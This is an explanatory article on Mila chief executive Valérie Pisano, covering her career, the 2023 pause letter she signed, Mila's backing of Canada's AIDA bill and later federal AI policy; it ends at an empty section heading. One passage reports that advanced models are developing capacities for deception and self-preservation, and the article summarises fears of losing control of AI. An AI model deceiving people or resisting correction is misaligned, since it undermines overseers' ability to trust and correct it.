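# Valérie Pisano, head of Mila, on responsible AI and the 2023 pause letter

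## Who is Valérie Pisano, and what does the head of Mila do?

Valérie Pisano is the president and chief executive of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, a non-profit research institute in Montreal linked to the Université de Montréal and McGill University. She has held the post since May 2018. In March 2023 she signed the open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems, and she now sits on the Canadian prime minister's council on AI. She and Mila's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have always had different jobs, and in her first years at Mila they talked about rather different things. His views are easily mistaken for hers because he is much better known and has said much more about the dangers of AI.

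### Career and appointment

Pisano is a manager who trained as an economist. She has a master's degree in applied economics from the business school HEC Montréal and began her career at the consultancy McKinsey & Company. In 2014 she co-founded the Mobïus Bias Project, which aimed to get businesses talking about women in leadership. The notes for The PNR's podcast *Expanding creativity with Valerie Pisano, President & CEO @ MILA* (2021) make clear that the project concerned unconscious human bias. The blurb for a later podcast, The CEO Series' *Valérie Pisano, President and CEO of Mila* (2025), wrongly presents it as a new initiative on bias in AI, which would give her a background in AI ethics that her official biographies do not support. From 2016 she was Chief Talent Officer at Cirque du Soleil, where she looked after the "experience and engagement" of 3,500 employees and artists.

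Mila (2018) announced Pisano's appointment on 3 May 2018, and she started on 21 May. (Some accounts wrongly give 2019.) The reasons given at the time were about growth, which suggests that she was hired to build an organisation. Pierre Boivin, the businessman who chairs Mila's board, said that Mila "must drive the rise of artificial intelligence and economic development in Quebec", and that its work would cover training, research, technology transfer and social dialogue. Bengio said that her experience would help Mila grow as a research organisation and a catalyst for industry. Neither man mentioned the risks of AI, and the closest the announcement comes is Boivin's reference to social dialogue.

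### What Mila is

According to Mila, Bengio founded the laboratory that became the institute in 1993. Mila specialises in deep learning, a method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Today's chatbots and image generators are built on this method. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work in this field.

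The laboratory became an institute because of government policy. In March 2017 the federal government asked CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to coordinate a national AI strategy and to establish three centres of excellence: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Boivin tells this history in Mila's *Annual Report* (2020) for the year to March 2019. Mila incorporated in July 2017 as a joint effort of the Université de Montréal and McGill, with Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal taking part. (Mila's website dates its non-profit status to 2018, the year in which it acquired a chief executive and a permanent board.)

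Mila was small when Pisano arrived. In early 2018, the four institutions pooled a team of 180 people. Mila now has a community of nearly 2,000 researchers and other professionals and over 150 industry partners, according to her official biography, Mila's *Valérie Pisano*. The table draws on that first annual report, on Mila's *Annual Report* (2020) for the following year, and on Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report*.

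| | Early 2018 | March 2019 | March 2020 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 9 | 41 | 64 | 197 |
| Student researchers | 140 | 265 | 389 | 1,222 |
| Partners | – | 19 | 42 | 176 |
| Annual revenue (millions of Canadian dollars) | 0.2 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 57.2 |

The first revenue figure covers only the 255 days to 31 March 2018, and the 176 partners may include some organisations that are not companies. The growth is large even allowing for both. Most of the people counted are professors and students at the member universities, so Mila's chief executive does not employ them the way the head of a company laboratory employs its researchers.

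A board of directors oversees the institute. The first board took office in May 2018 and had twelve members from universities and business. Mila's *Board of Directors* now lists eleven people: Boivin as chair, six university leaders, and four executives from the insurers Intact and iA Financial Group, the technology consultancy CGI and the company Airudi. Pisano has attended as an observer, according to an earlier version of her biography, Mila's *Valérie Pisano*.

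Most of Mila's funding is public. In the year to March 2019, government grants made up 84 per cent of revenue. A year later the share was 66 per cent, because industry sponsorships had risen from about $0.2 million to $2.3 million. The two largest slices of Mila's pie chart for 2024–25 are 62.5 and 22.5 per cent. Going by the order of the legend, these are probably government grants and industry contracts, which would be worth roughly $36 million and $13 million.

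The Quebec and federal governments both fund Mila. Mann (2019) reported in *Quebec AI institute Mila opens giant new facility in Montreal* that Quebec had committed $80 million over five years and that another $44 million was coming through CIFAR. Quebec granted a further $36 million in February 2026 (Mila, 2026). The federal AI strategy of June 2026 committed more than $200 million to the three national institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Of that, $130 million is for turning AI research into commercial products, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

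### The chief executive and the scientific director

Mila has two leaders, Pisano and Bengio. Mila (2018) named Bengio scientific director on 16 May 2018, five days before Pisano started, and described them as its new leadership, working with the board.

The scientific director chairs Mila's Scientific Council and sets the direction of its research. Mila (2025) described these duties when Hugo Larochelle, a former head of Google's AI laboratory in Montreal, took the position in September 2025. Researchers have a say in the appointment, since the board and the Scientific Council together appointed the seven-member search committee. Bengio had left the role that March to spend more time on AI safety, and he said in Mila's (2025) statement that the role's administrative duties were hard to reconcile with that work.

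As chief executive, Pisano is responsible for Mila's staff, premises, finances, partnerships with companies, and much of its contact with governments. She also represents Mila abroad, and its *Canadian AI Going Global* presents her as the central figure in its international outreach during 2025, particularly in Europe.

The two leaders also divided the subject matter in the first annual report, where each signed a separate message. Pisano wrote about the new building, the recruitment of professors, the spaces for start-ups and the "consortium of companies" that had become partners. Bengio wrote that researchers should think harder about the "potential negative consequences of certain scientific advances". He also brought up the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles that several Mila researchers had helped to draft. Pisano's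 message a year later again covered partnerships, start-ups and events, along with Mila's projects against COVID-19. Chief executives use annual reports to report on the organisation, so this division may not mean much, but Bengio's warnings in those years can't simply be credited to Pisano.

### Mila's own interests in AI policy

Pisano's job gives her a stake in the policies that governments consult her about. Ottawa funds the national institutes through contribution agreements. The *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* by ISED, the federal industry department, explains that part of what the government wants in return is help for Canadian businesses to develop and use AI. An institute that gets public money to spread the use of AI has an obvious reason to want more of that money, and some reason to dislike rules that would slow adoption.

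The new building also had 13 corporate laboratories when it opened in January 2019, involving firms such as Facebook, IBM and Samsung, according to Global News' *Massive new centre for AI research opens in Montreal* (2019). Mila offers its industry partners help with research projects, shared workspace and a chance to recruit its graduate students. It has since taken a more direct interest in commercial success. In January 2026, according to headlines in Mila's *News and Announcements*, it launched a fund with the investment firm Inovia Capital for companies that grow out of research, and joined the consultancy Bain & Company in urging Canada to build AI companies at home.

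These interests don't all favour light regulation. Mila also trains professionals in responsible AI and advises organisations on it, and demand for both would presumably rise if companies faced stricter legal requirements. When Pisano welcomed Quebec's $36 million in 2026, she made a commercial case for responsible AI, saying that by putting people and ethics first "we make responsible AI a unique competitive advantage". The idea that ethics and growth support each other is convenient for an institute that both governments and companies pay. It may still be correct, and nothing here shows that funding decides what she says. But when she asks a government to spend more on AI research, she represents a likely recipient of the money.

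### Responsible AI and AI safety

The phrase "responsible AI" in that quotation needs defining, because people often use it interchangeably with "AI safety" and the difference affects what her statements mean.

Responsible AI is work on the fairness, privacy, human rights and social effects of AI systems in use. An early example at Mila is Biasly, a tool for finding gender bias in written text. Four researchers, Yasmeen Hitti, Carolyne Pelletier, Andrea Eunbee Jang and Ines Moreno, set out to label examples of biased language and train an algorithm on them, so that it could detect such language in other AI systems' training data. Systems that learn from biased text can reproduce the bias when people use them, which is a known and present harm.

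AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including deliberate misuse and the loss of human control. For example, researchers at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio started and Mila incubated, want to build what they call Scientist AI, a system that gives truthful answers about the world without acting in it on its own. Mila's *Leading in a New Era*, the web version of its 2024–25 report, ties the project to evidence that the most advanced models are developing capacities for deception and self-preservation. The worry is that systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and it grows as the systems become more capable.

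The two kinds of work overlap. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, includes threats to privacy and disruption of the workforce among the risks it assesses, and many people care about both kinds of work. But someone can spend years promoting responsible AI without holding any view on whether humans might lose control of advanced systems, so support for responsible AI is weak evidence of concern about loss of control.

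### What she said before 2023

Pisano gave her fullest early statement in a 2018 interview in La Caisse's *Mila*, shortly after her appointment. La Caisse, the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, is a large public pension fund manager. It was not a neutral interviewer, because it was preparing to place companies from its portfolio in Mila's building and its chief executive at the time, Michael Sabia, sat on Mila's board.

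Pisano said Mila's mandate covers education, basic research, technology transfer and social dialogue. She described social dialogue as making sure that innovations meet the needs of industry "while remaining mindful of social and environmental issues". She said Mila's work should benefit society beyond its economic returns, and that this commitment set it apart from many other AI centres. Her examples came from health care. Mila's researchers had helped the company behind Bonjour-santé, a medical appointment service, build an algorithm that used 1,900 variables to cut waiting times in participating clinics to about 20 minutes. Imagia, a partner company, had technology for predicting pathology during examinations for colorectal cancer.

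When La Caisse asked what had drawn her to the job, Pisano said that something was happening in AI and that "it is the most important human change that we will experience". She concluded that Montreal had an opportunity to contribute and to have influence, and that her own task was to keep people with different perspectives working towards the same goals. She worried that the city's AI centre would be small next to what the United States and China were building, but she did not say that the change itself might go badly.

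At the opening of Mila's new building in January 2019, Bengio warned that the rest of the world was "pressing on the gas like crazy" and that Mila had to be able to compete. Pisano described Mila as a place to bring together the different parts of Montreal's AI "ecosystem", with a continued focus on fundamental research and its commercialisation. Both remarks appear in Construction Links' *90,000-square-foot MILA AI institute opens in Montreal* (2019), a repost of a press report.

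Pisano's page on Mila's website lists among her publications the white paper for COVI, a contact-tracing app that Mila researchers developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The app would use machine learning to estimate a person's risk of infection, and it was designed to avoid giving personal data to a state authority or a company. The COVI white paper argues that such a project must guard in advance against breaches of privacy and against stigma for people whom the app marks as risky. Guarding against these harms is responsible AI in the sense given above. The paper has many authors, so it's hard to tell how much of the argument was hers.

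Pisano appeared on The PNR's podcast in October 2021, when Mila had been growing quickly for three years. The episode's notes list how AI can help humanity, creativity at Mila, keeping its culture amid rapid growth, the role of talent in science, and Montreal's standing in the world. They do not list the dangers of advanced AI, and she does not raise them in the La Caisse interview, the 2019 press report or her two annual messages either.

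## What did she sign in March 2023, and what reasons did she give?

Seventeen months after that podcast, Pisano signed a letter about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, dated the letter 22 March 2023, and it became public on 29 March. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that it had over 1,100 signatures by that morning. FLI's count has since reached 31,810.

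Pisano very probably signed the pause letter, but she does not seem to have published her reasons. The letter raises so many different concerns that nobody can infer her reasons from her signature.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 only that March, and few organisations could train anything stronger. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter, said the call concerned "a very small pool of actors".

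The signatories did not define "more powerful". FLI later said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. One advantage of this measure is that a laboratory knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate where a threshold based on it would be. A fixed threshold would also become less strict over time, because better methods get more ability out of the same computation.

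The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but the letter contains no procedure for checking. The closest it comes is a separate request that developers and policymakers start building, among other things, oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. That tracking did not yet exist. If the laboratories could not agree to stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

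During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that complied with them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers would also help policymakers with reforms: dedicated AI regulators, the tracking already mentioned, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions that can cope with economic and political disruption.

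The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. FLI added that the call did not cover systems already on the market, so ChatGPT would have stayed available. Mila's researchers could presumably have continued nearly all of their work.

The letter's reasons for a pause concern both responsible AI and AI safety. Its best-known passage consists of four questions. The first two, about propaganda and the automation of jobs, mostly concern responsible AI. The other two, about minds that might replace humans and about losing control of civilisation, concern AI safety. The letter also includes a democratic objection, that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Someone could sign in good faith for any one of these reasons without finding the others very persuasive.

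### The evidence that she signed

The most direct evidence that Pisano signed the letter is EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, which reproduces the text with 28 prominent signatories. The seventh is "Valerie Pisano, President & CEO, MILA", listed between the politician Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI.

Some of the early names on the letter were false, so a copied list of signatories, which would normally be good enough, does not establish that Pisano signed. The names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had appeared and then disappeared by 29 March, when Patriquin (2023) reported on the letter in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt*. Other people denied having signed. The Future of Life Institute said that someone had leaked the letter on social media before its planned release, and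 that pranksters or worse had added names "maliciously". It said that it had improved its checks and that all the names at the top of the list were now genuine.

Pisano's entry looks genuine. EMSNow's list contains neither Gates nor Altman, which suggests (but doesn't prove) that it dates from after the clean-up. If EMSNow kept FLI's order, she was also near the top, among the names that FLI vouched for. Patriquin reports that Pisano confirmed on the day that Bengio "did knowingly sign", so she had good reason to check her own entry too. FLI provides an address for corrections, and there is no sign that she asked for one.

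Patriquin's report does not mention Pisano's own signature, however, and Mila did not advertise it either. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* names only Bengio. Its press advisory, *Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of signatories call for a pause* (2023), lists six of the "main co-signatories", including a co-founder of Pinterest and the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but leaves out Mila's own chief executive, which is a little odd. The simplest explanation is that the advisory was meant to attract journalists to a question session with Bengio, and famous names do this better. Mila may also have wanted to keep her signature separate from its own position, but that is a guess.

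Pisano, Mila's chief executive, signed the letter under her Mila title, but Mila itself did not join the call for a pause. It publicised Bengio's signature and his arguments without endorsing the letter as an institute. IVADO, another AI research organisation in Montreal, did endorse it, on 31 March. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), IVADO "adds its voice" to the call and notes that several of its leaders had signed. Mila had already taken a public position on regulation in general. Nine days before the letter came out, Mila (2023) and UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural organisation, had launched a book of 18 articles on the urgent need to govern AI.

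### Her reasons and Bengio's

If FLI's account is complete, Pisano had no part in writing the letter. FLI's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI warns that its answers to critics do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so its arguments can't be treated as hers.

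Her best-documented views from that year are in *Label AI-Generated Content* (Pisano, 2023), an essay in the July issue of the magazine *Maclean's*. She argued that people need to know whether a human or a machine made what they see. She wrote that ChatGPT had pushed society past "a point of no return" because AI tools had mastered human language. She said generative AI tools can now "counterfeit people", just as criminals counterfeit money. Most countries had no rules specific to AI and no clear penalties for using it to do harm. She described lawmakers as scrambling, with Italy temporarily banning ChatGPT over privacy and China drafting mandatory security assessments.

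This overlaps with part of the letter. Labels on AI content are close to the watermarking that the signatories wanted, and a flood of counterfeit people is close to their worry about propaganda. But the harms she describes come from people misusing AI tools, and many of them were already happening in 2023. She doesn't mention systems that escape human control in the essay's opening. It could have been written by a signatory who cared mainly about the letter's first question, or by one who had bigger fears but chose a practical subject for a general magazine.

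Pisano also discussed the letter's subject in a podcast episode, *Valérie Pisano on the Rise of AI and ChatGPT*, from Signal49 Research (then called the Conference Board of Canada). According to its notes, the episode explains "why AI leaders are calling for a temporary pause". The notes also mention the effects on workers and an opportunity "in the coming months" to set a path for responsible AI. It is unclear from the notes whether she explained her own reasons or those of other AI leaders.

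Bengio gave his reasons at length. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he cited an "unexpected acceleration" and said, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". At the press conference on the day of the release, he said that powerful tools can have negative uses and that "society is not ready to deal with that". He wanted better guardrails, more work on understanding and auditing very large systems, and international talks like those on nuclear weapons. He admitted that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions.

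Pisano and Bengio were both surprised by the speed of change. Pisano wrote of ChatGPT that "even we didn't expect this innovation to reach our everyday lives this quickly", where "we" means Mila. She was writing about how fast the public had taken up a product, while Bengio was also concerned about what the systems might become. By December he was warning of "a new species" whose decisions could endanger humans, in AFP's *Montreal research hub spearheads global AI ethics debate* (2023). Nothing Pisano published in these months goes that far.

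### Objections to the letter

Many critics thought that nobody could enforce a pause. In reply, FLI mainly argued that the leading laboratories would like to pause but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. It also pointed to the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in the 1970s and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules for continuing.

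The point about incentives is reasonable, but it makes verification more important. If each company would stop only when it could trust the others to stop, the pause depends on checks, and the letter contains very little about them. Asilomar is also an imperfect precedent, because the biologists were not competing for customers as AI companies are. Two days after the letter's release, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause.

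Another objection was that a pause would let other countries catch up. FLI replied that the pause would affect only the largest training runs, that nobody wins by building a system they may be unable to control, and that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. But FLI also admitted that the necessary reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause too short for others to catch up is probably also too short for those reforms. One possible answer is that six months was only a start, which was Bengio's view. The campaigner Wyatt Tessari L'Allié made a similar point in *AIGS Canada's statement on FLI's Pause Giant AI Experiments Open Letter*, writing that the policy was "unlikely to be sufficient on its own" but that the call captured a justified concern that AI was far outpacing governance.

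For Pisano, the question of competition partly involved Mila's own partners. Mila was almost certainly not training anything on the scale of GPT-4, so a pause would have had little effect on its laboratories. But AFP lists research facilities of Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Google as Mila's neighbours, so Pisano was asking some of the likely employers of Mila's students to stop their most ambitious work. Mila could also benefit from the letter, since the signatories wanted public money for technical safety research and more effort on making models interpretable, and academic researchers can do both. Her signature is therefore modest evidence of real concern. It went against some of Mila's commercial relationships, but she was one of more than 1,800 chief executives who signed, and Mila did not publicise it.

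Other critics said that talk of runaway machines drew attention away from the harm that AI was already doing. FLI replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive". It listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power among the present harms that deserved attention, and cited its own support for the European Union's AI Act. This is a good answer to the charge that FLI did not care, but a weaker one to the worry that politicians and journalists have limited attention and will give it to the more dramatic danger. That worry is directly relevant to Mila, where researchers had worked for years on problems such as gender bias in text. Pisano's choice of subject for *Maclean's* suggests that she, at least, had not lost interest in present harms.

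FLI also responded to the complaint that the letter fed AI hype. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match humans at almost any task, but argued that existing systems were dangerous enough. It cited researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. Here the head of a research institute has the opposite conflict of interest, because excitement about AI, including alarmed excitement, tends to attract students and funding.

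### What followed

No leading laboratory is known to have paused, and the companies went on to train much more powerful systems. In late 2026, limits on the pace of AI are still only proposals, and official interest has moved towards growth. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) includes a complaint from a member of Canada's AI strategy task force that only four of its thirty members focused on safety.

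Two later statements were more specific about the danger. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from 2025, has 134,015 signatures and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Signing either would be much clearer evidence of a person's view of advanced AI than signing the pause letter, which also mentions propaganda and jobs. Whether Pisano signed either is unconfirmed.

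She was still discussing a slowdown in June 2025, when the journalist Amanda Lang interviewed her for the podcast episode *Why we're not ready for the new AI* (2025). One topic was whether governments should "put the brakes on" the unregulated development of AI, but the episode's description does not give her answer. According to the description, she explains why people dramatically underestimate the latest technology. Its main example is that AI agents could make 40 per cent of today's skills irrelevant within five years.

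## What have she and Mila asked Canadian governments to do?

Mila made its clearest request to a Canadian government in April 2023, twenty days after the pause letter came out, when it circulated an open letter urging Parliament to pass a law on AI. Pisano's own requests are fewer and vaguer. On CBC radio in 2025, she called for more guardrails, but she does not seem to have said publicly which rules she wants. She welcomed the federal AI strategy in 2026 and has sat on the prime minister's council on AI since October 2026.

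### How AIDA would have worked

François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced Canada's consumer privacy law and set up a privacy tribunal.

AIDA would have required companies and others who developed or deployed "high-impact" AI systems to deal with the risks of harm and biased output. The bill also aimed to prohibit anyone from making a system available if its use caused serious harm to people, according to IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast*.

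The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, which are detailed rules that the cabinet would have made later under the law, without a new act of Parliament. Companies therefore couldn't tell from the bill whether their products would be covered, and nobody could tell how far the law would apply to the powerful models that the pause letter was about. The government expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to finish the regulations and bring them into force.

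An AI and data commissioner would have enforced the rules under the industry minister, whose department also promotes and subsidises the AI industry. The bill exempted tools that private companies develop for defence, intelligence and national security.

### Mila's letter of April 2023

By the spring of 2023, executives were complaining that the bill was too vague, and digital rights groups thought it too narrow. On 14 March, a group of organisations and individuals asked four opposition politicians to have their parties vote against it, in *Party leaders urged to vote against the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a Canadian coalition.

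Champagne called an "emergency meeting" of his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired, in Montreal on Friday 14 April. Mila's letter came out the following Tuesday. Hemmadi (2023) reported 78 signatories that day in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, while IT World Canada counted 75. The signatories included Bengio, professors from the Université de Montréal and the University of Alberta, partners at a law firm, and the chief executives of technology companies such as AltaML and Kinova Robotics. IVADO joined a day later with *Support for C-27's Bill Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023).

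Hemmadi also obtained an email in which a Mila executive asked people to sign. The executive wrote that the minister "is concerned and has solicited the support of [the] Council", and that the opposition was delaying the bill with technical procedures. If Parliament did not adopt it before the summer break, it might be delayed until 2024. So the letter was at least partly a response to a minister who wanted help with his own bill, and whose department oversaw the strategy that helps fund Mila. The signatories may still have been sincere, and Bengio certainly wanted regulation.

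The same email listed Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory, along with the chief executives of large companies including National Bank and Cirque du Soleil. None of them appeared on the published letter. Jeremy Gio, a spokesperson for Mila, said Hinton had withdrawn; Hemmadi doesn't report a reason. As for the executives, Gio said Mila had settled on a short list of people from the "immediate AI ecosystem".

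It is unconfirmed whether Pisano signed. Neither Hemmadi nor IT World Canada mentions her, and Hemmadi does not name the executive who wrote the email, who could have been Pisano or one of her colleagues. She probably knew about and approved of the campaign, since she is responsible for much of Mila's contact with governments, but she does not seem to have made any public statement about AIDA.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened with the pause letter, which Pisano signed but Mila did not endorse. A publicly funded institute presumably found it much easier to support a bill backed by a minister than a halt to the work of companies that recruit its students.

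### Should Parliament have passed the bill quickly?

The signatories argued that Canada should pass a flexible law soon rather than wait for a perfect one. They called AIDA "directionally sound" and said that a framework filled in by regulations and standards would be "agile enough to adapt" as AI changed. They expected that without quick action, Canada would face "significant delays" before it had rules to guide companies and protect people. They also argued that the law would prepare Canadian firms for similar requirements in Europe, Britain and the United States, and that passing it early would show foreign buyers that they could find trustworthy AI in Canada.

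The letter had at least two versions. IT World Canada quotes one in which the signatories ask the parties to "adopt AIDA before the summer". In his reply to the letter, Michael Geist, an internet law professor at the University of Ottawa, quotes a milder version, in which they ask the parties to "move AIDA forward" by then and say amendments "can and will take place" in committee. It is unclear which version came first. The difference matters because adopting the bill by the summer was close to impossible, while moving it forward only required a vote to send it to committee.

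Geist objected to the timing, among other things. He counted at most 43 sitting days before the summer. In that time, MPs would have had to hold hearings, go through the bill clause by clause, and debate and vote on it before the Senate did its own review. The privacy part alone needed months of hearings. Witnesses typically get five minutes for opening statements, so an expert on both AI and privacy would have had to choose which part of the bill to try to fix.

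Geist's larger complaint was that AIDA contained too little to pass. It left "virtually all of the heavy lifting" to regulations that would take years, and the government had never held a full public consultation on it. He wanted the government to scrap AIDA, make privacy reform the priority and start again on AI with a real consultation.

Teresa Scassa, another law professor at Ottawa, agreed that Canada urgently needed to regulate AI but doubted that this was the right bill. "Parliament is being asked to sign a blank cheque," she told IT World Canada. She also thought the minister responsible for encouraging the industry should not be the one to enforce the rules. Champagne had asked his advisory council for its support, but the council was not united. Scassa was a member and had seen Mila's letter without signing it.

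The argument for flexibility had some merit. ChatGPT appeared five months after Champagne introduced the bill, and a detailed list of regulated systems from June 2022 might have become outdated. The two-year wait for regulations was also a reason to start early. Scassa replied that making regulations is not particularly agile either. I think the disagreement depends on how much one trusts the minister who would write the rules. People who trust the minister will want the framework in place so that work on the details can begin, while those who don't will see the details as the real law and want Parliament to keep its say over them.

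Civil society groups shared Scassa's worry about the minister's two roles. On 25 September 2023, the day before the House of Commons industry committee began to study the bill, 45 organisations and experts published an open letter to Champagne. According to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's statement *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach*, they wanted the government to end the industry department's sole control over AI regulation and to extend the law to the public sector, including security agencies. Mila's signatories could answer that the committee was free to add an independent regulator, but that would have been a large change to a bill they were asking MPs to pass quickly.

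### How the bill ended

MPs sent the bill to committee on 24 April 2023, six days after Mila's letter. The committee began its study five months later. Late in the year, after many witnesses had testified, Champagne published 38 pages of proposed amendments to AIDA, nearly as long as the original text. Thirty organisations and experts responded by asking for a fresh start, in ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*.

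Bengio gave evidence for Mila by video on 5 February 2024, as the House of Commons' *Témoignages* (2024) and openparliament.ca record. That April, nearly 60 organisations, companies and experts called on Champagne to withdraw AIDA, according to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024). In their letter, which ICLMG (2024) published, they complained that they had been inadequately consulted by the government or "not consulted at all". The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

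Both sides' predictions were partly right. Mila's signatories were right that missing the summer of 2023 would mean a long delay, and the executive who feared the bill would slip to 2024 underestimated that delay. Geist was right that Parliament could not properly review the bill by the summer. He thought it might at best make some progress in committee, but it did not get even that far. Champagne's amendments also support Geist's view that the original bill badly lacked detail, although the milder version of Mila's letter had allowed for changes.

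The critics' alternative has not produced an AI law either. In December 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, told a Commons committee that the government was preparing a new privacy and data law, according to the House of Commons' *Témoignages* (2025). By June 2026 it had not introduced one. Geist had recommended roughly this order, with privacy first, but not such a long delay. Mila's signatories could fairly say that an imperfect law would have been better than three years without one. That assumes Parliament could have passed it, and the regulations would still have taken until at least mid-2025.

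### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The federal government did create a body to study the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio had backed the idea in an interview in November 2023, just after the first international AI safety summit (Hemmadi, 2023, *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*). He also wanted companies to need a licence for advanced models, granted only if they showed independent scientists that their systems were safe. Champagne did not rule this out, but said he would watch what Canada's allies did.

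The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) opened in November 2024, according to ISED, two months before AIDA died. It has a budget of $50 million over five years. It carries out and funds research, and the government now wants it to do more evaluations of AI models, but it does not license them. The institute can look for dangerous abilities in a model, but Canada has no general AI law under which a regulator could act on what it finds.

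Mila takes part in CAISI mostly through individuals. Bengio chairs the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which helps CAISI choose its research priorities, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. Catherine Régis, a law professor with a research chair at Mila, belongs to CAISI's research programme at CIFAR (2025). When the government set up Bengio's group in February 2025, it also added more executives from companies such as Cohere, AltaML and Canadian Tire to its main AI council. According to The Logic, the researchers would advise on the technology's downsides and the executives on its adoption.

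Pisano does not seem to have commented on the creation of CAISI or taken a position on licensing.

### Guardrails and the AI for All strategy

Pisano made her most direct call for protection on *The House*, CBC radio's political programme, on 11 October 2025. The notes for CBC's *Will AI make or break Canada?* (2025) describe her "perspective on needing more guardrails to protect Canadians" and contrast it with a government "charging ahead" with AI to boost the economy. Solomon appeared in the same episode to explain how the government would balance innovation and safety.

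The interview was well timed, because a task force was then advising Solomon on a new national strategy. But it is unclear from the notes whether "guardrails" meant privacy rules, labels on AI content, tests of advanced models or something else, and the word may have been the producers' rather than hers. The interview is good evidence that she thought existing protections were inadequate, but there is little in it about what she would add.

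Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Most of its targets are economic, including $200 billion of additional growth, 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years, and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. The safety measures in his announcement include stronger privacy protection against deepfakes and surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to set prices), an online safety regime that covers chatbot users, and more model evaluations by CAISI. Apart from the evaluations, these are mainly responsible AI measures.

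Critics thought the protections came too late and lacked detail. According to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*, the government gave no dates for the privacy and online harms bills and made no concrete commitment to regulate the AI industry beyond those bills. It said only that it would work with the companies and other countries on the most advanced systems. Sara Austin, who runs the charity Children First Canada, said the government had "put the cart before the horse" by promoting adoption before safeguards were in place.

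Austin's complaint resembles the case for guardrails that the CBC notes attribute to Pisano, but she welcomed the strategy. In Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), she said it reflected values Mila had always championed: scientific excellence, innovation, "the safety and responsible deployment of AI", and attention to culture and language. She wanted the country to "deploy this vision with an acute sense of urgency", and did not mention the missing bills. It was Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, who brought up CAISI in the same release.

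This doesn't show that she had changed her mind since October. The heads of institutes rarely criticise a strategy on the day it promises them money, and the government had held up several of Mila's projects as models. She also got something close to the labels on AI-generated content that she had called for in her 2023 *Maclean's* essay. The government said it would work on watermarking such content, which Carney called "fundamental". Still, she had an obvious opportunity to ask for the guardrails in public, and she didn't ask for them in her statement.

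### The National Council on Artificial Intelligence

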